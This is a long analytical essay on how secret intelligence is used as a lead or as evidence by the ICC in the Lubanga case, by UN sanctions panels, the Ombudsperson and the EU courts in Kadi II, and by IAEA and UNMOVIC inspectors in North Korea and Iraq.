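The court has no jury, so the judges who read the confidential files also decide the verdict. The trial judges regarded this as an advantage, because they would know what effect a document might have on their decision. But a document that helps the accused on one charge may damage him on another, and he cannot answer an accusation he has not seen. When Lubanga's lawyers argued that the judges could review the material, they accepted that it might include something incriminating.

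### Too many documents, and none for the judges

The prosecutor could probably have managed if he had taken fewer documents in confidence. The appeals judges thought that his substitutes might have worked if "only small numbers of documents" were at issue. With only a few such reports, his staff could have looked for other witnesses to the same events or dropped a charge. But he had taken so many that they made up a large part of his case file, and he had relied on getting permission later for whatever he needed. Each time he was refused, he had to find a replacement elsewhere.

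The prosecutor would also have been in a much better position if the judges had been free to read the two hundred documents. It would have taken them some time, but they could have identified the important ones and told the UN which it most needed to release. The appeals judges were "particularly concerned" that he had promised secrecy even from the court, because this stopped the trial judges from assessing whether the trial could be fair. He had a choice, since under the UN's agreement with the court the two sides "may agree" on such terms, which the appeals judges read as leaving room for other arrangements. He was supposed to consider what the documents were likely to contain, and how they might matter to a defence, before deciding on what conditions to accept them.

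The prosecution's best reply to the trial judges was that it could not have opened the Congo investigation without the UN's confidential material, and could not have asked the UN about specific issues before seeing any of it. This may well be true of the first months. It is a less convincing reason for keeping the same confidentiality terms for years, and for applying them to documents the prosecution had already identified as possible exhibits.

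### How the trial resumed

In July 2008 the prosecutor asked the trial judges to lift the stay. They refused on 3 September because too many obstacles to disclosure remained. On 14 October he reported that the providers had agreed to give the trial judges, and if necessary the appeals judges, "complete and unfettered access" to the documents. He tried to withdraw the parts of his appeal about the meaning of Article 54(3)(e), saying they no longer needed a decision. The appeals judges ruled on the article's meaning anyway, because the justification for the stay depended on it.

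The appeals judges upheld the stay on the facts as they stood on 13 June. They explained that the trial judges could lift it if the obstacles disappeared, but had to review it from time to time and might have to make it permanent if the delay itself had made a fair trial impossible. On the same day, the appeals judges reversed an order for Lubanga's release. According to *Confidential Investigations (Article 54(3)(e) ICC Statute) vs. Disclosure Obligations* (Ambos, 2009), the trial judges lifted the stay on 18 November, and the trial opened on 26 January 2009. The delay also prolonged the detention of Lubanga, who had been in the court's custody since March 2006.

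The providers refused for months to let the judges see the documents and agreed only after the trial had stopped. The timing suggests that the stay persuaded them, although negotiations were already under way and the judges' promise of secrecy had won over some providers earlier. The prosecutor had no comparable leverage in 2004, because there was no trial that the UN risked losing.

The same prosecutor had collected 1,632 confidential documents that he considered relevant to a case against two other Congolese men, Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui, over an attack on one village on a single day. Judge Sylvia Steiner criticised the practice but did not halt the case. It was still at the hearing that decides whether charges go to trial, where the standard of proof is lower, and the prosecution had already disclosed hundreds of exculpatory items. Ambos accepts that summaries and similar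 evidence may be enough at that stage, but argues that the defence must receive every exculpatory item afterwards.

The confidential documents caused problems again after Lubanga's trial had begun. International Justice Monitor reported that Judge Fulford opened a hearing by saying that "our old friend Article 54 (3) (e) has returned".

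## UN sanctions: panel reports, listing decisions and the courts

The UN Security Council puts people under sanctions without a trial. A committee of the Council's fifteen members adds a name to a list, and every state must then freeze that person's money. Many committees also have a panel of experts, a small group of investigators who report on who is breaking the sanctions and how. These reports only advise the committee, but a listing is a binding finding, so a bank has to block the account even if nobody there believes the allegation.

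Governments supply secret information for both UN panel reports and listing decisions. A panel often prints what a government has told it without naming the government, and a sanctions committee can act on grounds that the listed person never reads. In 2013 the European Union's highest court had to decide what should happen when a listed man asks for the evidence against him and the authorities have none to show.

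### How panels should treat secrets

A panel cannot compel evidence, because the Council's resolutions only urge states to cooperate. An expert who wants a ship's papers or a bank's records has to ask for them, and governments that dislike the sanctions often do not answer. Much of what a panel knows about hidden trade therefore comes from the few governments that have satellites and listening stations and want the sanctions to work.

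In December 2006 a working group of Security Council members set out methods for handling confidential material in paragraphs 21 to 28 of its report (S/2006/997). It asked experts on sanctions panels to rely on verified documents and their own observations, and to corroborate their findings with credible sources. A panel that uses information under a label such as "official but confidential" should try to check it against independent sources. Where possible, experts should also show the people and firms they name the evidence against them and give them a deadline for replying.

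When a panel report attributes a claim to an unnamed government, readers learn only that some official stands behind it. They cannot tell whether the official saw a ship being loaded or read about it in another service's report. If an expert then finds matching port records, the claim has served as a lead, and the finding can rest on the records.

But the standards do not bind the panels. In *Resolution 1732* (2006), the Security Council only took note of the working group's methods "with interest" and asked its subsidiary bodies to take note of them too. Nobody can annul a panel's report for ignoring the standards. A committee can object to a weakly sourced paragraph, and a government named in it can object more forcefully, but a firm that a panel has wrongly accused cannot challenge the report in court.

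The *Compendium* of the High Level Review of United Nations Sanctions records that panel members wanted clear, public methods partly because states would then feel safer sharing information. The review also proposed letting panels use the UN's own secrets as leads. The Secretary-General would let them read internal UN reporting, including the confidential cables that UN missions send to headquarters, on condition that they used it for "background understanding" and did not cite it publicly without the originators' consent.

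### "According to a Member State"

The UN panel on North Korea published its last report in March 2024. North Korea may not export weapons, and the panel had been investigating whether the country was shipping ammunition to Russia for the war in Ukraine. One ship the panel followed was the Angara. According to the account of the report in 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), information from member states identified the ship as a known ammunition carrier that had moved hundreds of containers from the North Korean port of Rajin to Dunay in Russia.

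Satellites can photograph a ship in port and containers on a quay, but usually not what is inside a closed container. The accusation of arms trafficking therefore depends heavily on the member states' description of the ship as an ammunition carrier. Without it, the record shows only suspicious voyages. A reader who distrusts those governments can accept every photograph and still reject the accusation.

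Attributions became more explicit after the panel ended. Eleven states, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the panel's work. MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) repeatedly attributes claims to "an MSMT participating state". With this attribution, it reports that North Korea had sent Russia more than 20,000 containers of munitions and related material since September 2023, and that Russian-flagged ships had delivered as many as 9 million rounds in 49 shipments between January and mid-December 2024. The same attribution appears under its map of the ships' routes and its images of the containers.

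The MSMT also printed a lower estimate that covers a longer period. The Open Source Centre, a research organisation that works from public information, put the deliveries at 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds between August 2023 and March 2025. The two estimates might be compatible, since the centre counted only two calibres and the government said "as many as" 9 million. But nobody outside that government can check, because the report does not explain how the government reached its figure.

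Other parts of the report rest on objects that investigators could examine. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined the remains of missiles recovered in Ukraine between January and August 2024. It identified them as North Korean from the shape of certain steering parts, the pattern of bolts around the igniter and Korean lettering on components. One missile carried the number 113, which may stand for 2024 in the North Korean calendar. Three members of the UN panel also travelled to Ukraine in April 2024, shortly before their mandate ended, to examine a missile that had hit Kharkiv that January. They concluded that it was North Korean but, according to a Euromaidan Press account based on Reuters reporting, could not independently establish where it had been launched or by whom.

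The missile debris and the estimate of several million shells in the 2025 report support a finding that North Korean weapons reached the war in breach of the embargo, and this evidence does not depend on an unnamed government. Much of what the report adds about scale and repayment comes only from such a source. This includes the figure of 9 million, the claim that North Korea sent at least 100 ballistic missiles, and the claim that Russia repaid it with data that improved the missiles' guidance.

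A footnote can also make a claim look better supported than it is. The report cites a participating state for the claim that Russia had given North Korea air defence systems, and a South Korean news agency for the details. The agency was quoting the top security adviser of South Korea, which belongs to the MSMT. The participating state may well be another country, but if it is South Korea, the claim and the details come from the same government.

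Unnamed governments are sometimes right. A participating state reported that North Korea had sent more than 11,000 troops to Russia in late 2024, and in April 2025 both North Korea and Russia acknowledged the deployment. This confirmed that troops had gone, but not the unnamed governments' other claims.

### Monitoring North Korea after the UN panel

Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in March 2024, and it expired on 30 April. The panel had existed since 2009 and published 20 reports. The MSMT accuses Russia of ending the panel to avoid scrutiny of the arms trade that it had begun to investigate. Russia's ambassador to the UN had complained that the panel recycled biased information and studied newspaper headlines and poor-quality pictures. He had an obvious motive for saying so, but a panel that depends so heavily on a few governments is open to that complaint.

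The change affected who could object to a claim before publication. The panel worked under the Council's committee and, according to the United States Studies Centre's *The new face of North Korean sanctions monitoring*, included experts from the United States, South Korea, China and Russia. If an American agency gave the panel a photograph, a Chinese or Russian expert could ask what it proved. This made the panel slow and quarrelsome. The MSMT's members are the governments that provide the secret information, and they do not include China or Russia.

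RUSI's *New body to monitor North Korea sanctions enforcement faces doubts about legitimacy* (2024) quotes Aaron Arnold, a former member of the panel, predicting that many states, including those most at risk of exposure, would not find the new Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) credible without a Council mandate. The *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, notes that some Council members still seem to see the MSMT as having less authority than a body the Council had set up. It suggests admitting more states and explaining more about how the team operates.

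The MSMT has adopted some of the old panel's practices. Before publishing its third report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), it notified 35 countries that the report would mention North Korean workers on their territory. (The DPRK is North Korea.) It printed the replies that contained new, substantive information or described action a country had taken. Under that wording, the MSMT would not print a simple denial, whereas the 2006 standards refer to a chance to review and answer the evidence itself.

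The report draws on participating governments and public sources. The MSMT admits that it cannot independently verify everything in the media reports it cites, but says that the material matches its own understanding and gives it "high confidence". That check is weaker than it sounds, because if the team's understanding already came from its members' intelligence, a matching news story adds something only if the journalist had a different source.

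The team estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work abroad. The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026) gave the number as "around 100,000". In the newspaper's account, North Korea did not dispute the number but argued that its dealings with other countries were legitimate and that no third party had any right to investigate them.

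The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reported that in October 2026 eleven countries and the European Union endorsed the MSMT's findings and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and its workers abroad. Some of these governments now supply the information, publish the finding and impose the penalty. Under the UN system, the information went through a panel with Chinese and Russian members, and a committee had to agree to the penalty.

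The MSMT's members do not consider it a good replacement for the panel. In their *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO) in September 2026, they asked the Council to restore the panel with its old strength and structure. The Council is currently unable to do so. In August 2026 its North Korea committee had no chair, because members could not agree on who should lead which committee.

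### How a name reaches the list

Each UN sanctions regime has its own committee and list. The regime with the most developed rules covers Al-Qaida and ISIL (Islamic State). A state that wants to add someone to the list files a statement of case explaining why the person meets the criteria, what kind of information supports this and how the person is connected to others on the list. The state may mark parts of the statement as confidential to the committee and may ask the committee not to reveal that it made the proposal.

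The other members then have a fixed period to object. If nobody does, the name goes on the list. Members can ask for more information, but the committee cannot make the proposing state produce the intelligence behind its statement. A diplomat from a small country may receive two pages of allegations from a large ally, with no good reason to doubt them and no way to test them.

The committee publishes a narrative summary of its reasons when it adds a name. According to the Charity & Security Network, the UN Secretariat must also notify the state where the person is thought to be, and the state of nationality, within three working days. Advance notice would let the person empty the account, so they can answer only after the freeze.

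Listing has severe and immediate consequences. When the committee added an individual in March 2026, that person became subject to an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo (UN Security Council, *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry*, 2026). The Council ordered these measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so they bind every member state.

An outsider cannot tell from the published summary whether secret information served as a lead or as evidence. Suppose the summary says that a trader sent money to an armed group through a shop in Dubai. The proposing state may have bank records, or it may have one intercepted call mentioning a trader with the same surname. The summary could read the same in both cases, because it gives the committee's reasons but not the proof.

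### The Ombudsperson

In 2009, after European courts had begun to review the asset freezes, the Security Council created the office of the Ombudsperson, who independently examines requests to be removed from the Al-Qaida and ISIL list. Lang (2021), in *Non-judicial adjudication in International Law*, traces the negotiations and concludes that a court was never a serious possibility. The office covers only this list, so a firm listed over North Korea has to use the Focal Point for De-listing, a separate UN office with weaker powers.

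The Ombudsperson spends several months collecting information from states, the UN's monitoring team and the petitioner. She then discusses the case with the petitioner, often in person, and writes a comprehensive report with a recommendation. If she recommends removal, the name comes off the list after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep it or one of them takes the matter to the Security Council. Before 2011, a single government could quietly keep a name on the list after she had recommended removal. Now it would have to take the matter to the Council, where five members hold vetoes.

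Chatham House's *UN Sanctions, Human Rights and the Ombudsperson* reports that the Ombudsperson asks whether there is sufficient information for a "reasonable and credible" basis for listing. She applies this test to present circumstances, so a man who left an armed group years ago may succeed in his request for removal even if the original listing was justified. The standard is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court requires. She may accept information that no trial would admit, but she has to be able to explain why she believes it.

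The UN Ombudsperson can consider classified material only if states let her see it. One report by her office records a new arrangement with Canada for access to such material and a formal agreement with Austria, the only formal agreement at the time. Other states have made less formal arrangements. None of these commits a government to showing her everything in a given case, and she cannot order a government to disclose its files.

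Suppose the trader asks to come off the list, and the proposing state tells the Ombudsperson that it has an excellent recording but cannot let her hear it. Her report has to say whether the information she has gathered is sufficient to support the listing. She knows only that a government claims to have a recording, so if there is little else, she should recommend removal. The government can still ask the other committee members to keep the trader on the list, and they may trust it without hearing the recording either.

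If the state plays her the recording, she may use it both as a lead and as evidence. She can ask the trader, without saying why, where he was in the spring of 2014 and who ran his shop. If he produces a lease showing that he had sold the shop by then, the recording has led her to something that clears him. If his answers are vague and the voice on the recording sounds like his, she may rely on it to recommend that he stay on the list. He would then have lost because of evidence he never heard, though an independent person would at least have listened to it.

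The Ombudsperson's report to the committee is also confidential. The committee may release a copy, redacted where necessary to protect confidential material, to the state that proposed the listing or to the petitioner's state of nationality, residence or incorporation. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2016) counted five requests for copies in one reporting period, all of which the committee approved. The petitioner receives reasons but not the report, so his own government, which he may have fled, can read more about his case than he can.

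A special rapporteur on human rights examined whether the UN Office of the Ombudsperson had corrected the "due process deficits" of the Al-Qaida sanctions (United Nations, 2012). He thought the office had improved matters but wanted its decisions to bind the sanctions committee, which states did not agree to. By 26 September 2024 the office had accepted 111 petitions, with no new ones since its previous report (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2024).

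### Kadi and the evidence that nobody produced

The UN put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its sanctions list in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the freeze as it applied to him, partly because nobody had told him the reasons for it. The UN committee then released a summary of the reasons. The European Commission sent him the summary, read his reply and kept the freeze, and he sued again.

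The EU's lower court, the General Court, ruled for Kadi in 2010, but with some reluctance. It acknowledged that criticisms of the 2008 judgment were "not entirely without foundation" and noted the "serious difficulties" that governments and EU institutions had described, according to EU Monitor's *Judgment of the EU General Court in Case T-85/09 KADI II*. The Commission, the Council of the EU (which represents the member governments) and the United Kingdom appealed to the Court of Justice, arguing that European judges should not second-guess the Security Council on a matter of international security. That court's Advocate General, who advises its judges, also favoured a much lighter review.

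The judges rejected that advice on 18 July 2013. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2013), usually called Kadi II, they held that a listing needs a "sufficiently solid factual basis". A court has to check whether the reasons given are true, not only whether they would justify a freeze if they were. One true reason is enough if it could support the decision on its own.

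The burden of proof lies with the authority, so Kadi did not have to prove that he had never financed terrorists, which would have been close to impossible. Once he contested the reasons, the Commission had to examine his objections and, if necessary, ask the UN committee, and through it the state that had proposed his listing, for more information. Carter-Ruck, the law firm that represented him, notes in *Kadi II ECJ confirms annulment of Mr Kadi's EU listing* that the authority need not produce everything behind its reasons. But what it does produce has to support them.

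The judges also explained that a court may request any relevant material, confidential or not, and that the authority cannot refuse on grounds of secrecy. If the authority does not want the listed person to see an item, the court first considers whether disclosure would harm security. If the court is not convinced, it lets the authority choose between disclosing the item and not relying on it.

If the judges are convinced that an item must stay secret, they may still use it, but they must look for ways to offset the person's disadvantage, such as having the authority give him a summary. They must also consider how much less the item proves because he could not answer it. Suppose a secret report claims that a man met a terrorist financier in Geneva on 3 May. If he learns of the alleged meeting and offers no account of that day, the report may keep most of its weight. If he learns only that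 he has "links to financiers", the judges should trust the report much less, since he might have been able to show that he was in hospital that day.

Kadi II therefore lets judges count secret information as evidence against a person, not only as a lead, though they must read it first and give it less weight. Judges at the International Criminal Court may also read confidential files without the defence, but the dispute there was over documents that might help the accused, whereas in a sanctions case the files may hurt the person sanctioned.

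Under the court's last rule, if the authority produces nothing, the judges decide on the material they have and disregard any reason for the listing that this material does not support. They do not have to find that the authority lied or that the person is innocent.

In Kadi's case the judges had no secret evidence to read in a closed hearing. The summary alleged, among other things, that a foundation he had set up worked under an organisation linked to Osama bin Laden, and that planning for an attack on an American facility might have taken place at a Sarajevo bank in which he held shares. It also alleged that his firms in Albania had passed money to extremists, but this was too vague for him to answer because it did not name the firms or give dates. The judges found most of the other allegations detailed enough to answer, but he had denied them and the EU authorities had offered no information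 or evidence in support, as the abstract of the note *Commission v. Kadi* records. The court therefore upheld the annulment of the freeze.

The Commission probably could not have done otherwise. Its file was essentially the UN's summary, and the government that had proposed listing Kadi, which was not a party to the case, held whatever proof existed. The EU had turned another body's finding into law without seeing the evidence for it. But UN members must freeze the funds of people the Security Council lists, according to the court's press release, *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court's 'Kadi II' judgment* (2013), so the EU faced a real dilemma. An EU court that lifts a freeze can leave governments in breach of their duty to the UN. In Kadi's case that conflict had already ended, because the committee had removed him from the UN list in October 2012 after the Ombudsperson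 reviewed his case.

In November 2013, the judges applied the rule to a later case in which the authority did claim to have secret proof. The EU had sanctioned Fulmen, an Iranian company, for allegedly installing electrical equipment at the Fordow nuclear site. The Council of the EU said that the evidence came from confidential sources but showed none of it to the judges, who upheld the annulment of the measures against the company. The information may have been accurate, but the judges could not give weight to evidence they had not seen.

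### Labelling a secret, showing it to a reviewer, or leaving it out

Suppose an intelligence service records a trader discussing a purchase of machine tools for a banned missile programme, and his government wants him stopped. A UN panel might publish the allegation in a report and attribute it to an unnamed member state. The trader could then respond to the allegation but not challenge the recording, and his bank might close his account after reading the report, though no rule required it to. The government would have disclosed only the allegation and kept the recording secret.

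An intelligence service gives up more secrecy when it shows the recording to an Ombudsperson or a judge. She can ask how the service identified the voice and whether the man was joking, which readers of a panel report cannot do. But she hears only one side, and she may not know that the trader's family uses "tools" to mean spare tractor parts. Giving the trader a summary can help, because he might explain the word if he learns which conversation is at issue, but a more precise summary reveals more about the recording.

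A court that excludes a secret recording of a call gives a sanctioned trader the best protection against a false accusation, but it also frees him from sanctions if the accusation is true and the recording is the only proof. Under Kadi II, the government can avoid this by showing the recording to the judges or by substantiating a different reason for the listing, since the judges need only one good reason to uphold it. An intelligence service that used the recording to find a seller's order book can put the order book in the file without mentioning the call.

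A panel's label seems a reasonable way to treat a claim that has no binding consequence, as long as readers understand the label and the panel has tried to check the claim. A labelled claim is much less acceptable as the basis for an asset freeze. Yet the Security Council's committees have some of the weakest safeguards when they impose the strongest measure. Any review comes months or years later, and Kadi spent eleven years on the UN's list.

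Governments reply that some threats can be proved only by intelligence. A man who finances bombings may carry cash, use informal money changers and keep no accounts. The only person he has told may be a cousin who informs for an intelligence service. A freeze is meant to take effect before an attack, when a criminal court would have nothing to try. If judges insist on seeing the informant's report, the service may lose the cousin as a source, and if foreign judges insist, the service that collected the report may never share another. A state that withholds its evidence may therefore have a strong case that it cannot prove in court without losing the source.

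This is a serious argument, and Kadi II does not fully answer it. The court offers a closed hearing, but a government that does not trust the judges to protect its secrets will not use one, as the United States showed at the Yugoslavia tribunal. In an EU case, the material may also belong to a state outside the EU, which has no duty to the court and no reason to care what the judges think of it. If the material is withheld, the judges can still insist on reasons backed by evidence, but a dangerous person may then recover his frozen money.

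Secret information may be the only proof available, which is a reason to let a trusted person examine it. It does not justify keeping the information from every outsider, though governments sometimes want it to. If the only evidence is a report that no outsider may read, outsiders cannot tell a person listed by mistake from a well-hidden financier, and the government that proposed the name has little incentive to look for its own mistakes.

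Governments can also adapt to the rule in a way the judges may not have wanted. The Council of the EU has often supported its later listings with press articles and other public material, which it can show to anybody. If an intelligence report persuades ministers to list someone and officials then gather press articles to justify the listing, the court reviews the articles. These may be a poorer account of the person than the secret report, and they may contain the errors of journalists who were briefed by the same governments, but the person can at least answer them.

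## Weapons inspectors sent by intelligence tips: North Korea, Iraq and Syria

A sanctions committee that receives a secret tip can only decide whether to believe it, but a weapons inspectorate can send someone to look. If its inspectors come back with samples, it can show the results to every government and keep the tip secret. The accused state, however, decides whether to let the inspectors in. Between 1992 and 2011, international inspectors followed up intelligence about North Korea, Iraq and Syria. North Korea refused them access, Iraq let them in, and Syria let them in once, after it had cleared the site.

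The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on the North Korean, Iraqi and Syrian cases. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat, ran the agency during the North Korean dispute. He later led the UN's search for chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles in Iraq.

### North Korea's plutonium and its waste

A country that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA and let inspectors check the declaration. North Korea joined in 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992. Its declaration on 4 May included a small quantity of plutonium. North Korea said it had extracted the plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in 1990, in a single operation at a nearly finished plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

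Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from the plant. Plutonium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with slightly different weights, and the proportions depend largely on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor. Plutonium and waste from the same operation should therefore match. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), they did not, and neither fitted the history North Korea had given for the fuel. The agency noticed the inconsistencies in July 1992.

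Blix explained the problem to the UN Security Council in an informal briefing in April 1993, which the IAEA (1993) published. The waste did not match the declared plutonium, which suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste that inspectors had not seen. Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves that did not match, and said that there should be two more somewhere. The analyses also suggested that North Korea had run several extraction operations, not one.

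The agency itself had found all this in material that North Korea had presented to it, so its grounds for doubt did not depend on any government's intelligence. But the samples could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams, which would hardly matter, or kilograms, which might be enough for a bomb. To find out, inspectors needed the rest of the waste.

The waste from extracting plutonium is much harder to hide than the plutonium itself. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, Blix said, but extracting each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. If North Korea had secretly extracted five kilograms, it would have had to store about 1,000 cubic metres of waste.

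The United States had given the agency information about places at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre that looked like waste stores, though the agency's documents identify the source only as a third party. In September 1992 North Korea let agency officials briefly visit two places. They decided that one had nothing to do with nuclear work and dropped it. The other was a building under military control. The officials were told that it had one storey, and they saw some military equipment inside but nothing nuclear.

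The agency later saw satellite pictures taken during the building's construction, which showed a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. Its layout strongly suggested a store for nuclear waste. Pictures from that autumn showed workers covering another site with earth. They had erased the road to it and planted trees and shrubs. The agency recognised the layout because it closely resembled a waste site near Baghdad that its inspectors had visited.

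### A demand for a special inspection

Agency inspectors ordinarily go to places that a state has declared. The agreement with North Korea also allowed "special inspections" elsewhere if the agency considered North Korea's information inadequate for its work. The agency had to consult North Korea first and needed its agreement to get access. Disputes could go to arbitration, but if the Board decided access was "essential and urgent", it could call on North Korea to act without waiting for the arbitrators.

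This power had mattered little while the agency concentrated on declared sites. Then, in 1991, inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, a country that had passed the agency's ordinary checks for years. Blix told the Board that December that no inspectorate could search a whole country blindly. He said inspectors needed outside information, including intelligence, and had to examine it critically because a government might have ulterior motives for offering it. He thought refusing such information altogether would be worse than getting an occasional bad tip.

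Blix was reluctant to use the power against North Korea. On 30 November 1992 he asked its atomic energy minister for an informal visit to the two places, with permission to take samples. He relied on an earlier North Korean invitation to see any site, declared or not. He expected this to cause less drama than a special inspection, which the agency had never carried out at an undeclared site. The minister did not refuse outright, but North Korea did not give permission.

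In January 1993 senior agency officials went to Pyongyang to press the request. The North Koreans objected that the sites were military and non-nuclear, and that the agency had relied on information from a third party. The agency's team answered that its doubts had come from its own samples and North Korea's own statements, and that given those doubts it could not ignore information about the two sites.

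North Korea's objection had some merit. The country's most powerful enemy had supplied pictures of a military building, and an international body was now asking to go inside. If pictures alone were enough to open a base, any government with satellites could use inspectors to spy. The samples made that abuse less likely here, because the agency already had an open question that it could answer by testing the waste. The agency also offered to discuss ways to protect legitimate military secrets, as long as inspectors could still take samples.

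Blix formally requested a special inspection on 9 February. Later that month he put the dispute to the Board, which met in closed session because the briefing contained confidential inspection data. Staff explained the mismatch and showed the governors the satellite pictures. On 25 February the Board adopted a resolution without a vote. It declared access to the two sites essential and urgent and asked Blix to report back within a month.

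North Korea replied on 10 March that it could not consider receiving inspectors during an American and South Korean military exercise. Two days later it announced that it would leave the treaty, which required three months' notice. On 16 March it said that it could not receive the agency's inspection teams.

On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. China and Libya voted against the resolution and Pakistan abstained, according to The Independent.

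### What the finding rested on

The Board found that North Korea was breaking its inspection agreement, and that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons. It did not find that North Korea had secretly made plutonium. The resolution, included in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General on the Implementation of the Resolution* (1993), recorded that North Korea had given no positive response by the end of March.

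According to Blix's report of 31 March, North Korea was in non-compliance because it had denied access to the two sites and to information that the Board had called essential, and had refused the ordinary inspections that check a country's opening declaration. The breach was therefore the refusal, which anyone could confirm by reading North Korea's telexes.

Without the satellite pictures, two reasons remain: the mismatch between the samples and the refusal of the ordinary inspections, which had nothing to do with the two suspected sites. The refusal of the special inspection is less independent of the pictures, because they were the main reason for asking to see those sites, and the Board had looked at them before it declared access essential. The pictures were therefore evidence for the decision about where inspectors had to go, but only a lead on whether North Korea had cheated. North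 Korea could have responded to them by letting inspectors go downstairs.

The Arms Control Law blog post *An IAEA Special Inspection of Parchin?*, about a military site in Iran, argues that a special inspection is only a request. The safeguards agreement provides for access "in agreement with" the state, and the Board may merely "call upon" a state to cooperate, a phrase that international lawyers usually treat as non-binding. On this reading, a state that refuses has made a sovereign choice and broken no obligation, and the agency's remedy is arbitration or the International Court of Justice.

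Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, takes the opposite view, arguing that a state commits a serious breach if it refuses a special inspection or ignores a call from the Board for essential and urgent action, because doing so frustrates the whole agreement. He explains that the drafters doubted the agency could often prove that a state had diverted nuclear material, so they also let the Board report a state whenever the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion.

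Carlson's argument about North Korea is stronger than the blog's. Under the clause on urgent cases, the Board may call upon the state to take "the required action without delay", even while a dispute is before arbitrators, which would be a strange way to describe a request that the state is free to decline. Even if the blog is right about the clause, the Board could still report that the agency was unable to verify, and North Korea had also refused inspections that the blog accepts as obligatory. The blog's argument is stronger where a state accepts every ordinary inspection and refuses only the special one.

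The finding did not settle how much plutonium North Korea had. Nearly ten years later, the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) still reported inspection work that the agency had been unable to do since 1993. By the time of the report, North Korea was disabling the agency's seals and surveillance equipment.

### Iraq: open doors

In Iraq, inspectors had the access that North Korea refused. The Security Council had required Iraq to disarm after the 1991 Gulf War, and UN inspectors worked there until December 1998. They returned on 27 November 2002 under a resolution demanding Iraq's immediate, unconditional and active cooperation. The IAEA covered nuclear weapons, while UNMOVIC, a newer body led by Blix, covered chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles.

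The United States and Britain said they had intelligence that Iraq still had banned weapons. Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, described how UNMOVIC used such information. Very few people received it, in strict confidence. Inspectors had to analyse it critically, and it helped if more than one source gave the same information. Blix recalled that in 1991 several inspections based on a government's tips had exposed important parts of Iraq's nuclear programme.

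But Blix would not put the intelligence itself into his findings. He said that governments had many sources that inspectors did not, and that inspectors had to base their reports only on evidence that they could "themselves, examine and present publicly". Intelligence could therefore serve only as a lead, as under a similar rule at the Yugoslavia tribunal. The tribunal's rule protected the provider of the information, who could waive it. Blix's rule protected the inspectors' credibility, so even with a government's consent he would have needed to be able to check the information.

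The UN teams visited many places in a short time. The first set of totals below comes from *The Security Council, 27 January 2003* (Blix, 2003), the second from Blix's February briefing, and the third from UNMOVIC's quarterly report, as published by the New Zealand news site Scoop.

| Reported on or up to | Inspections | Sites | Sites never inspected before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2003 | About 300 | More than 230 | More than 20 |
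| 14 February 2003 | More than 400 | More than 300 | No figure given |
| 28 February 2003 | More than 550 | About 350 | 44 |

Blix did not tell the Council how many of these sites intelligence agencies had suggested, so nobody can calculate the intelligence's success rate from his briefings. The count of new sites is a poor estimate of that number, because a tip can concern a factory that inspectors had visited in 1995, and inspectors can choose a new site without a tip.

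He did describe the results. In one case, intelligence led inspectors to a box of about 3,000 pages in a private home, much of it on enriching uranium with lasers. Blix suspected that Iraq was hiding papers in scientists' houses and thought this was unlikely to be the only case. Iraq replied that researchers sometimes took work home. Either explanation could account for the box, but the inspectors could at least show it to other people and argue about it.

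Other tips led to places that held nothing banned. Sometimes the inspectors found ordinary munitions, which Blix thought useful because it showed that lorries moving weapons around Iraq were not necessarily carrying banned ones.

Blix applied the same reasoning to part of the American case. On 5 February the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, had shown the Council satellite pictures of a munitions depot. American analysts had identified trucks there as decontamination vehicles for chemical weapons and took the movement of munitions for a clean-up before inspectors arrived. Blix pointed out that Iraq had declared the depot and would have expected inspectors to visit, and that the two pictures were taken several weeks apart. He said the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine.

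Neither side could settle this from the satellite images. An image can show a truck parked beside a bunker, but the person judging whether it carried decontamination equipment or water usually already has a view about the bunker. UNMOVIC could send inspectors to the depot, but the trucks and their cargo might be gone before they arrived.

Intelligence agencies also said that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile units and hid banned work underground. Blix's *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (7 March 2003) reported that inspectors had found mobile food-testing laboratories, workshops and seed-processing equipment, but no evidence of banned activity. They had also searched for underground rooms, using ground-penetrating radar in several places, and found none for chemical or biological weapons. Blix told the Security Council that he would rather have twice as much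 good information about sites than twice as many inspectors.

### What Iraq's own papers showed

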